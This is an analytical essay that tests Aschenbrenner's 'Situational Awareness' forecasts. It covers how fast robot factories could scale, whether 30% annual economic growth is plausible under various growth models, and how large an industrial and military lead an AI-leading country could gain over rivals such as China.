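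Each supplier in turn has to buy machines and tooling, such as the moulds and dies that shape a part. A change to the robot's design can make the tooling useless, which discourages companies from ordering much of it while designs are still changing. AgiBot told Global Times that building a working prototype, designing a robot for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are entirely separate challenges. AI engineers could help with all of them, most obviously by designing robots with fewer and simpler parts, but someone still has to make the tooling.

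Buildings take longer, and Forethought estimates one to two years for a new factory, or less than a year when people are really trying. If a plant takes 18 months to build and output doubles every year, a company has to start building capacity for 2.8 times its present output. If output doubles every four months, that rises to 23 times, and the company has to start before it has sold the robots that would justify the expense. Few companies would take that risk without a government guarantee or great confidence in the forecast.

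Permits could add to the wait. In the Patel interview, Aschenbrenner complains that American permits can take a decade and that solar panels next to a data centre can take years to connect to the grid. He was talking about power for AI, but a large robot plant would need similar approvals.

### The case for a faster ramp

Converting existing plants would shorten the wait more than anything else. A car plant has a building, a power supply, permits and workers who know mass production. If conversion took six months instead of 18, a company doubling its output every four months would need to prepare for only 2.8 times its present output. Car plants have plenty of capacity for this, since 10 million robots, at an assumed 60 kilograms each, weigh about as much as 400,000 cars. Forethought also expects companies to reuse existing plants at first, and by the time they need new ones, better robots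 may have made construction cheaper.

HumanoidMegaHub reports that Tesla is converting the former NUMMI car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus robot, and a headline on the site gives 2027 as the year Optimus ships. This will be the best test so far of how long it takes to convert a car plant to make robots. The relevant period runs from the last car to the first month of steady robot output, because a half-finished line can produce a ceremonial first robot.

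Money is unlikely to be the obstacle if the robots work. Roland Berger projects that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000. Ten million a year would cost $200 billion to $300 billion, or 3 to 4% of the $8 trillion that Aschenbrenner expects the world to invest in AI each year around 2030.

Recent forecasts have also been too low. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments of humanoid robots from 28,000 to 50,000. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) predicted that shipments would grow by 107% this year, but Counterpoint found that world shipments in nine months were already 138% above the total for 2025. Shipments grew this much while robots were still unreliable at most jobs, so demand could rise much faster once they become reliable.

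AI-directed labour would help too. Making the factories that build robots and their parts ten times as productive would provide 3.3 of the remaining 7.3 doublings. Even a threefold gain would provide 1.6. But the gain would come only once, and only if the factories' machines could keep up with the workers.

### The case for a slower ramp

Most of today's buyers want robots for shows, research and data collection. These markets can become saturated, and if their orders slow before factory customers are ready, output could stall for a year or two. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that logistics, manufacturing and car making will account for 72% of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026, so the mix of buyers would have to change abruptly for that prediction to come true.

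Long-range forecasts show growth slowing. IDC predicts shipments of 510,000 robots in 2030. Counterpoint's nine-month total plus another quarter like the third would put 2026 shipments at about 54,000, so reaching IDC's figure would mean doubling every 15 months. At that pace, output would reach 10 million a year around 2035. Such forecasts extrapolate from an ordinary market, so they are a fair guide unless AI suddenly makes robots much more capable, in which case they would be too low.

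Nautilus objects that forecasts from the AI frontier tend to overestimate how fast anyone can change the physical world. It also suspects that Aschenbrenner's argument is circular, because robots are supposed to collect the data that AI lacks, but somebody must first supply the robots. This is less of a problem than it was in 2024, because companies now buy thousands of robots to collect that data. The objection about pace is stronger. The fastest row of the table requires a complex product to double every four months for more than two years, and nothing in the 2026 figures shows that happening.

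Forethought's estimates also tend towards the middle of the table. Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year once robots have taken over physical work, but an appendix to the same note ends with an estimate of "a few years".

### Assembling robots and reproducing a factory

A plant where robots assemble robots might not be the start of an industrial explosion, even if it looks like one. Suppose making a robot takes 200 hours of human work, counting everyone from the foundry onward, and 20 of those hours are final assembly. If robots did all the assembly, people would still do 180 hours of work per robot, so the same number of people could make only 11% more robots. Tesla and Figure both plan production lines that use robots, according to Counterpoint. Those lines would be a useful trial of the robots, but would provide little evidence about the other 180 hours of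 work.

Reproducing the factory is even harder. Someone has to make the machines that wind motors, grind bearings and cast metal, then the machines that make those machines, and also the chips, sensors, cables, building and power supply. Forethought similarly says that a single robot probably won't be able to copy itself. A whole set of factories might be able to, with each making parts for machines in the others. Many of these machines wouldn't be humanoid.

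Growth can speed up before robots do all the work, but the work they cannot do limits how far output can rise. If people still do 10% of the work across all these factories, a fixed number of workers can support ten times the present output, or 3.3 doublings. If people do 1%, the limit is a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, and at 0.1% it is a thousandfold, or 10 doublings. Buying the missing parts from ordinary suppliers does not remove the limit, because the suppliers' workers count too.

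Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few years is therefore plausible for a first factory that robots build and run with parts from ordinary suppliers, especially if companies convert existing plants and robots can already do skilled work by 2029. It is much less plausible for a set of factories that can reproduce itself without human labour, because he allows no separate time for automating the suppliers. Readers can judge a company's announcement of a robot-built factory by the number of human hours that went into it, including the hours at every supplier. If that number falls by half with each new factory, the explosion has probably begun. If it stays the same while the number of robots grows, the company has automated only its own assembly line.

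## Checking the economic growth the essay expects

Aschenbrenner predicts in Situational Awareness that the economy could grow by 30% a year or more. The prediction depends on his argument in footnote 12 that robots would remove the limit set by a fixed number of workers. Under that limit, each factory or tool that companies add increases output by less than the one before. This reasoning is standard economics, but removing the limit does not by itself produce 30% growth.

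### Growth with and without robots

Economists often describe production with the formula *Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*). Here *Y* is a year's output, *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is labour, *A* is productivity, and *a* is about a third. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, and doubling output takes eight times the capital.

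Capital also wears out. If an economy invests a share *s* of its output, has capital worth *v* times its annual output, and loses a share *δ* of that capital to wear each year, its capital grows at a rate of *s*/*v* − *δ*. With *s* at 25%, *v* at 2 and *δ* at 5%, capital grows by 7.5% in the first year but output grows by only about 2.5%, so *v* keeps rising. When *v* reaches 5, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops unless the economy gets better technology or more workers.

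If robots supply labour in proportion to capital, so that *L* = *bK*, the formula becomes *Y* = *A* × *b*^(1 − *a*) × *K*. Output is then proportional to capital, so the ratio *v* stays constant and the whole economy grows at *s*/*v* − *δ* for as long as it can keep adding capital.

| Share of output invested | Capital-output ratio | Annual growth with 5% wear |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 25% | 2 | 7.5% |
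| 25% | 0.71 | 30% |
| 70% | 2 | 30% |

The first row uses the values that Jones and Tonetti (2026) chose for the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. At those values, robots would let growth continue without more people but would hardly speed it up. The growth rate in the second row would be extraordinary for a rich country, but is only a quarter of Aschenbrenner's 30%. Growth would reach 30% only if people lived on 30% of what the economy produces, or if machines produced their own value in under nine months instead of two years.

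### What a robot worker would have to cost

The ratio could fall that far if artificial workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate that computer hardware able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. Their model then gives growth of 30% if 20% of output is invested and wear is ignored.

They leave out the cost of the robot's body, but their formula can include it. Growth is about 1,262 × *s* × *c*^(−0.7), minus depreciation, where *s* is the share of output invested and *c* is the cost in dollars of replacing one human worker. The table assumes that 25% of output is invested and that a robot costs $25,000, which is in the middle of Roland Berger's projected range. The last two rows also assume that robots and computers last five years and that other capital depreciates by 5% a year.

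| Artificial worker | Cost per human worker replaced | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only, with no wear | $15,000 | 38% |
| Computing and robot, working eight hours a day | $40,000 | 3% |
| Computing and robot, working 20 hours a day at human speed | $16,000 | 20% |

A robot's lifespan and working hours therefore matter as much as its price. Robots that last only five years and work one shift a day would barely speed up growth.

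The formula also assumes that an economy can make up for missing equipment with extra workers. If an artificial worker costs $15,000, growth is fastest when each one has only about $6,400 of other equipment. An American worker has about $390,000 of capital, by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. Cleaning or packing might need very little equipment, but a chip plant needs a great deal however many robots work in it. If every artificial worker needed as much capital as an American has today, growth would be about 2%. Much of that $390,000 is in homes and offices that robots don't need, so the capital each robot needs is probably between the two figures. Counting the machinery per robot in the first highly automated factories would narrow the range considerably.

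### What technical progress must add

Better technology can make up the difference, because a rise in *A* means more output from the same machines. With 25% invested, productivity would have to rise 2.8-fold to lift growth without further progress from 7.5% to 30%. Jones and Tonetti put productivity growth in American private business at 1.2% a year since 1950. The rise would take 86 years at that pace, or about nine years at ten times that pace.

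Growth would pass 30% sooner than that, because rising productivity also adds directly to output. If productivity rose by 12% a year, the robot economy would start at about 20% growth and pass 30% in roughly five years. Robots alone would probably not produce the growth Aschenbrenner expects, so his growth forecast depends heavily on his separate forecast that AI will fit a century of research into a decade.

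Erdil and Besiroglu examine whether this progress could speed up further progress. More output pays for more research, which raises productivity and so increases output again. But new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that research effort in the United States has to grow by about 3% for each 1% rise in productivity. Even so, growth in their model would keep accelerating as long as doubling all the machines and robots multiplied output by more than about 1.6. If robots can do every job and nothing else is scarce, doubling the machines and robots should multiply output by 2.

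### The growth rates in the essay

Situational Awareness mentions economic growth of 30% a year and several doublings a year in chapter II, and "tens of percent" in chapter IIId. These rates are easier to compare as doubling times.

| Growth rate | Where it comes from | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Long-run American growth per person | 35 years | 1.2 times |
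| 20% a year | Low end of "tens of percent" | 3.8 years | 6 times |
| 30% a year | Chapter II | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 90% a year | High end of "tens of percent" | 13 months | About 600 times |
| 300% a year | Two doublings a year, chapter II | 6 months | About a million times |

The 30% figure is the one to test. It fits within tens of percent, so the two chapters disagree only about the doublings. For the whole economy to double twice a year while investing 25% of its output, its machines would have to produce output worth as much as themselves in about two months. A robot industry that reinvested most of its output could double much faster than the economy around it. Aschenbrenner may have had such an industry in mind, but he gives the doublings as economic growth rates.

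Others in the industry disagree about the speed too. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* contrasts Aschenbrenner's 30% growth with two figures from people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who heads the company, gives 10 to 15%, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, gives yearly doublings in the 2030s.

### What Hanson's growth modes can support

Aschenbrenner draws historical support from Hanson's series of growth modes, which ends with a world economy that doubles every 15 years. Growth became about 270 times faster with farming, 15 times faster with science and commerce, and four times faster with modern industry. Repeating the first jump would make the economy double every three weeks. Repeating the second would make it double every year, and repeating the third would make it double in just under four years, which is growth of about 20% a year.

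The three past jumps in growth can't confirm a figure of 30% a year, because their pattern allows the next doubling time to be anything from three weeks to four years. The jumps have also been getting smaller, and the size of the first and largest depends on a guess about prehistory. If the hunters' economy doubled every 100,000 years instead of every 230,000, that jump would be less than half as large. The biggest rise so far was about 3.5 percentage points, when modern industry took growth from just over 1% to nearly 5%. Going from there to 30% would add about 25 percentage points.

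The dates are no more certain. By the table's figures, hunting lasted about nine doublings, farming seven, and science and commerce three. Industry will have had more than eight by 2030, which is weak evidence that a new mode is due, because with only three completed modes the pattern could easily be coincidence.

An explanation of why growth sped up in the past would be better evidence than the pattern alone. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written by Tom Davidson, explains the acceleration as a loop in which ideas raised output, output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when higher incomes stopped leading to more children. Robots and AI could restore it, since output could again be turned into workers.

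Erdil and Besiroglu treat the historical record more cautiously. They reason that economic growth had become roughly 30 times faster since the farming era when a new obstacle, slower population growth, held it back. From this single case, they estimate a 40% chance that another obstacle will appear before growth speeds up a further tenfold.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu adds that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. China's best single years reached about 15%, so 30% would be only twice as fast. But those countries could copy technology that existed elsewhere, and a robot economy would have to invent much of its own. His opponent warns that economic models become less trustworthy the further conditions are from those the models were built to explain, and 30% growth is very far from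 those conditions.

### How far economists support the forecast

Aschenbrenner writes that such growth "follows fairly straightforwardly from economists' models". He is mostly right about models in which AI can do nearly all work. Erdil and Besiroglu find that a wide range of these models give explosive growth, which they define as world output rising to at least 30% above its previous peak within a year.

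Besides self-reinforcing research and cheap artificial workers, they describe a one-off surge. If AI quickly took over 90% of tasks and people and machines moved to the remaining 10%, output could rise a hundredfold. Growth would average 58% a year if this rise took ten years, or 26%, just short of the threshold, if it took 20.

They then estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

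| Chance of preventing it | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10–33% each | Regulation; scarce land, energy or other inputs; slow automation; AI too unreliable to trust with the work; growth that official statistics miss |
| 1–10% each | Research harder than expected; a preference for human-made goods; the failure of past inventions to speed up growth; physical limits |

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century, provided AI can do nearly all work. If the nine objections were independent and each had the middle probability in its range, there would be only a 24% chance that none of them prevented explosive growth. They answer that the objections are related, because AI clever enough to get round one obstacle would probably get round others. That is reasonable, but their estimate of even odds depends on it.

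Their estimate covers the years up to 2100, so it supports the possibility that Aschenbrenner describes much better than it supports his dates. An economist could accept every formula in their paper and still expect growth far below 30% in the 2030s.

### Tasks that remain slow

The most serious objection comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth cannot speed up much until machines do the vast majority of tasks, because the tasks people still do, which he calls weak links, hold back everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his favourite example, that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

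Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *x* of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *x*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). The elasticity *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They use 0.3, which means substitution is difficult. Unlimited software, about 2% of GDP, would then add less than 1% to output, and unlimited cognitive work, about a third of GDP, would add 18%. With an elasticity of 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody can measure directly for work that machines have never done.

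Aschenbrenner accepts the economists' reasoning when he discusses AI research, but replies that AI could automate all of this research, which is only a small part of the economy. He can't use the same reply for the industrial explosion, because factories depend on mining, transport, construction and repairs as well as thinking.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also becomes explosive once capital can do every task and keeps improving. In one simulation, automation continues as it has since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In another, all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk, Jones used updated simulations to show growth reaching 13% by 2040.

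The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, about twice the actual rate, so its calendar dates are too early. It suggests that, 20 years after machines of every kind begin to improve like computers, growth would still be well below 30%.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and replies that Jones underestimates how quickly automation will come. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly consider it implausible that AI would need more than 30 or 40 years to go from a noticeable effect on the economy to full automation, though they name general-purpose robotics as the most likely cause of a long delay. They add that weak links delay most of the growth until the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last obstacles. A slow start would therefore not show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about the eventual speed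 of growth.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds much faster growth, using a model that also contains bottlenecks. In its default simulation, growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of them. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) reach 15% growth by 2030 in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

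Models with similar bottlenecks can disagree this much because they make different assumptions about what happens to people whose tasks are automated. If machines take over 95% of tasks, the formula used by Jones and Tonetti multiplies output by 3.6, while Erdil and Besiroglu get a factor of 89 with almost the same elasticity. Most of the difference is because Erdil and Besiroglu move all the available workers and machines into the remaining 5%, which then gets 20 times the effort. Retraining would make that slow in practice, but many people would move over a decade or two, so the lower figure is too pessimistic as a long-run estimate.

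Which tasks remain also matters. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building as examples of work that people may do for decades. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would hold down GDP without stopping a robot factory, but a shortage of electricians could delay every new plant. The weak links that matter for Aschenbrenner's forecast are those in construction, maintenance and the supply chain.

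Jones and Tonetti's measurements are also uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". Under their main assumptions, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

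Forecasts for AI that leaves most physical work to people are lower still. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, which reach 18% growth a year. Goldman Sachs's forecast falls between them. It expects generative AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). A forecast for chatbots can be right without being evidence against the growth the essay expects from robots.

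National growth figures will not settle this argument soon. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, full and incomplete automation give almost identical growth for 75 years. The share of income that goes to owners of capital is a better long-run measure. Jones and Tonetti put this share at 42% in 2023. In their model, it rises to 100% under full automation but falls to zero if some tasks always need people.

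### Whether anyone would want the output

Because robots don't buy food or houses, doubling their number would increase production without adding customers, unlike doubling the human population. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't also invent better products. But they argue that there is plenty of unmet demand, because giving everyone in a country the standard of living of its richest residents would raise its output by orders of magnitude.

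People may also insist on human nannies, therapists or athletes, just as they still watch human chess players even though computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference applies to 5% to 10% of today's economy. Even if it applied to 25% and substitution were difficult, output could rise eightfold. That would take about eight years at 30% growth a year, so the preference might end the boom early but would not prevent it.

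They add that GDP could grow slowly while energy use, chip production or military strength grew explosively. If customers valued human attention far more than manufactured goods, a hundredfold increase in factory output might add little to GDP. Aschenbrenner's forecast of economic growth would then be wrong even though factories had expanded as he predicted.

### Land and energy

Land and energy must eventually limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, even with no gain in efficiency, output could grow about 70-fold before it ran out of land and a thousandfold before it ran out of sunlight. People have built on about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun.

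At 30% a year, the economy would reach the land limit in 16 years and the energy limit in 26. At two doublings a year, it would reach them in about three and five years. These limits allow 30% growth through the 2030s but rule out several doublings a year for more than a short period. The economy would reach practical limits sooner, since most of that land is farms, forest and pasture that people would not willingly give up.

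### Regulation and the exception for arms production

Aschenbrenner expects resistance, such as rules requiring lawyers and doctors to be human. Those rules would lower measured growth but hardly affect how fast factories multiply, whereas refusing building permits or grid connections would slow the factories directly.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold back growth for decades, because the gains would be enormous and any country that allowed robots would pull ahead. They cite Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example suggests that one country can't stop others from industrialising. It is weaker evidence about a country that refuses robot factories on its own land, because smugglers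 can't get around that kind of ban. Even a five-year delay would make Aschenbrenner's timetable wrong, though it would hardly matter over a century.

He makes an exception for arms production, where military competition might remove these barriers. This is plausible, since a government that feared defeat could override planning rules and guarantee orders. But an arms plant buys steel, chips and electricity from civilian suppliers, so the government would have to remove barriers for them too. Making weapons also leaves less output to reinvest in factories. Suppose a robot industry had a capital-output ratio of 0.7 and lost 5% of its capital a year. If it reinvested everything, it would grow at a continuous rate of about 138% a year and double every six months. If half its output were missiles and drones, the rate would fall to 66% and the doubling time would rise to about a year.

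An industrial explosion confined to arms production would be hard to see in national growth figures at first. If arms production began at 3% of the economy and doubled every year while everything else grew by 2%, total growth would be only 5% in the first year and 12% in the third, and it would not pass 30% until the fifth. Output figures for the arms plants and their suppliers would show the change years earlier, if governments published them.

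## Estimating the economic and material lead over rivals

Aschenbrenner predicts in chapter IIId of Situational Awareness that "within at most a decade" the leading country's GDP would "trounce" that of the countries behind it. Robot factories would also let the leader "dominate in pure materiel", meaning the quantity of military equipment, with what he suggests could be millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Both claims depend heavily on how long rivals take to start building their own robot factories, and he gives no figure for that.

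### How quickly a gap opens

Suppose two economies start out equal, and one then grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 2%. After *t* years, the faster one is (1.30/1.02)^*t* times as large. The table compares 30% with other growth rates for the faster economy, while the slower one stays at 2%.

| Leader's growth | Twice the rival's size after | Ten times after | Ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
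| 20% a year | 4.3 years | 14 years | 5 |
| 30% a year | 2.9 years | 9.5 years | 11 |
| One doubling a year | 1.0 years | 3.4 years | 840 |
| Two doublings a year | 6 months | 1.7 years | 860,000 |

If a country can reach 30% growth, the prediction that its GDP would trounce its rival's does follow, because its economy would be 11 times the size of the rival's after a decade. But this assumes the rival stays at 2% growth for the whole decade, even though it can see what the leader is doing and has strong reasons to copy it.

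### What a head start is worth

If the rival starts two years late and then grows just as fast, the ratio between them stops rising once the rival starts. At 30% growth a year, the leader stays about 1.6 times as large as the rival. At two doublings a year, it stays about 15 times as large, or 16 times if the rival did not grow during the delay.

| Head start | Lasting ratio at 30% a year | At one doubling a year | At two doublings a year |
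|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 3 years | 2.1 | 7.5 | 60 |

A two-year delay lowers an economy's output by 4% when growth is 2% a year, but by far more when growth is fast. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares this effect to the Tour de France, where riders a fixed number of seconds apart spread out when the road turns downhill.

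Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be militarily decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough. At 30% growth, greater industrial output can't explain this. He mentions a rule of thumb that attackers need three to five times as many troops as a well-entrenched defender. The leader would need a head start of 4.5 years to have three times its rival's output, and 6.6 years to have five times. The rule is about soldiers, so it is only a rough guide to drones, but an output ratio of 1.6 is well below three. His claims about short leads must therefore rest on better technology, unless growth is much faster than 30%. At two doublings a year, a two-year lead would bring material dominance without better weapons.

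Assuming equal starting sizes also favors the leader. If the rival began with twice as much industry, a leader with a two-year start at 30% annual growth would end up with only 0.8 times the rival's output.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects much faster growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could expand if robots did all the work with 2017 production methods. Physical output would double about once a year, so he concludes that a two-year head start means four times the production.

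That figure applies to an economy that reinvests almost everything and already has its robots. Binder calculates that if it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months, and a two-year head start would give it a 2.3-fold lead. He also expects the early build-out to be slow and electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time. A country two years into that build-out might have only 1.4 times its rival's electricity. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, however, allows for changes in production methods and estimates a maximum rate of one doubling every four to eight months. At that pace, a two-year head start would give a lead of between 7-fold and 55-fold.

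### Millions of interceptors and billions of drones

The quantities in the essay are far above what any country makes now. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia each produced roughly four million drones a year and that China could probably produce more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. In 2025, Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, the most advanced type for the Patriot air defence system, and in January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon to raise capacity to about 2,000 a year. Output has probably risen since, but not by enough to change the comparison.

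The next table shows how long it would take to reach a billion drones or a million interceptors a year if arms production grew as fast as the economy.

| Target and starting point | Increase needed | At 30% a year | At one doubling a year | At two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion drones, from 8 million | 125 times | 18 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| A billion drones, from 4 million | 250 times | 21 years | 8 years | 4 years |
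| A million interceptors, from 620 | 1,600 times | 28 years | 11 years | 5 years |

Aschenbrenner may mean stockpiles rather than yearly output, and a stockpile of that size would be easier to reach. A country that started by making four million drones a year and kept them all would have about four billion after ten years if output doubled every year. If output grew 30% a year, it would have about 170 million, which still isn't enough.

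A government could also spend a larger share of GDP on arms, and for drones this matters more than growth. At an assumed $500 each, a billion small drones would cost $500 billion, less than 2% of America's present GDP of about $30 trillion. The United States could afford them without an industrial explosion if it had the factories. A million interceptors at about $4 million each would cost $4 trillion, or 13% of GDP, which is hard to imagine outside a world war. After ten years of 30% annual growth, they would cost 1% of GDP. The claim about interceptors therefore depends on the industrial explosion far more than the claim about drones does, unless interceptors include the cheap drones that Ukraine already uses to ram other drones.

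Drone counts are easy to misread because they combine hobby-sized quadcopters that fly for 20 minutes with aircraft that can cross a country, and they often mix output with capacity or government orders. The American figure covers what one service buys rather than what the country could make. Ukraine and Russia make about the same number of drones, so four million a year gives neither side dominance. Aschenbrenner's claim depends on the ratio between two rivals making comparable weapons, which would be modest after a short head start at 30% growth.

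### Whether the leader in AI would lead in robots

Aschenbrenner mostly assumes that the country with the best AI will also have the most robot factories. China is currently far ahead in robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than the year before. American factories installed almost 38,500, up 12%, according to 李 (2026) in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*. The ratio is 9 to 1 and growing. If American installations grew by 30% a year and Chinese ones by 2%, the United States would need about nine years to match China's annual installations.

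China's share of humanoid robots is higher still, although counts differ. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites IDC's figure of more than 19,000 Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026. TechNode also reports another count that gives Chinese makers over 97% of a smaller world total. Both counts imply about 19,000 Chinese robots, but IDC's implies around 5,400 from the rest of the world, while the other implies fewer than 600. IDC may be counting robots delivered in China, in which case some of the 5,400 would be Chinese exports. Global Times reports that AgiBot alone had 43.1% of the world market by Counterpoint's count.

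These figures overstate China's lead in some ways. Most humanoids still don't do factory work. Domestic suppliers provided only 55% of the industrial robots that China installed in 2025, and installations from foreign suppliers grew faster, by 27% against 15%. China also has fewer robots per worker than the United States, which ranks eighth worldwide. The International Federation of Robotics puts China's figure at 166 for every 10,000 workers.

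The low density is not necessarily a weakness, because it means China has a very large number of factory workers whom AI could direct before robots are ready to replace them. If AI direction raised output several times over, as Forethought estimates, the country with the most factory workers would gain the most robots. China also has the suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as consolidating its role as the assembly hub for physical AI, with a "chokehold" on magnets and batteries. Nearly all robots and drones need magnets for their motors.

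Aschenbrenner provides much of the case against his own assumption. He writes in chapter IIId that if China can do one thing better than the United States, "it's building stuff". He notes that over a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely changed. He uses this to argue that China could build larger AI training clusters, but the same power stations, permits and construction crews would serve robot factories at least as well.

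Theft could close the gap in AI. Situational Awareness argues that security at American AI companies is so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or even a finished automated AI researcher. It dismisses the objection that a thief would lack the necessary practical knowledge, arguing that Chinese engineers already know how to train large models and could learn the missing recipe in an hour's phone call. This is fairly persuasive for software, but a robot factory is harder to steal, because a thief who had the drawings would still need tooling, suppliers and people who know how to run the line. Theft could therefore remove the American lead in AI without reducing China's advantage in manufacturing.

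In January 2026, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed this possibility for Forethought in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They considered whether authoritarian governments are better placed to expand industry this quickly, and whether a country that came second in AI could still come first in factories. For that to happen, the industrial explosion would have to last much longer than the lead in AI, which is plausible if industry grows 30% a year. Suppose each country grows at that rate once it has AGI, the United States gets AGI two years before China, and China starts with twice as much industry. China would still have about 1.2 times America's output after the American head start, and any extra delay from American permitting would add to its advantage.

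The argument is weaker if superintelligence quickly produces much better robots and factories, because the early leader could then make China's existing plants obsolete. It is also weaker if the United States can use its allies' industry. Japan and Germany were the third- and fifth-largest markets for industrial robots in 2025, but together with the United States they installed fewer than 100,000, well under a third of China's total.

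A test of Aschenbrenner's assumption therefore needs to measure two leads separately. The first is the number of months between an American AI model and a Chinese model that can do the same work. The second is the time each country needs to double its output of robots and their parts from its current level. Today's robot installations are a poor forecast of the second because they show how fast a country buys ordinary automation, not how fast its factories could copy themselves.

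### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

The most careful work on this question is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which Davidson wrote and describes as tentative. He agrees that if every country grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same, but not if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* is a constant. Here an economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

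Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. If one group of countries has 60% of world output and initially grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, the rest of the world, with 40%, initially grows at 20%. The larger group's output is 1.5 times the smaller's at the start, 2.25 times after two years and six times after three. After three years and four months, the formula gives the larger group infinite output. This is impossible, so the formula is useful only for showing how a gap widens before physical limits slow the leader down.

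The size of the lead depends heavily on how much growth speeds up. In its earlier note on the industrial explosion, Forethought expects robot numbers to grow faster as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply, with the number of robots doubling between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. In a simple example, two countries begin with equal numbers of robots, those numbers at first double once a year, and one country starts two years before the other.

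| Doublings needed for the growth rate to double | Lead when the rival starts | Lead two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 4 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 5 times | 11 times |
| 3 | 6 times | About 360 times |

In the last row, the leader would have 2,300 times as many robots after four years as it began with, but shortages of materials and energy would probably slow its growth before then. Accelerating growth could still make Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead brings material dominance true, but only if growth sped up within a few years and the leader kept its better manufacturing methods to itself. If the rival could copy those methods as soon as it started, both countries would grow equally fast and the lead in the last row would stay sixfold.

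A model from the research organisation RAND also suggests that leads can grow on their own. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two competing blocs whose technology, use of AI and computing hardware affect one another. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. In thousands of simulations with head starts of three months to two years, the follower caught up about 20% of the time. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of simulations, depending mainly on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds. In the rest, the gap kept growing but averaged only about 30% after 20 years.

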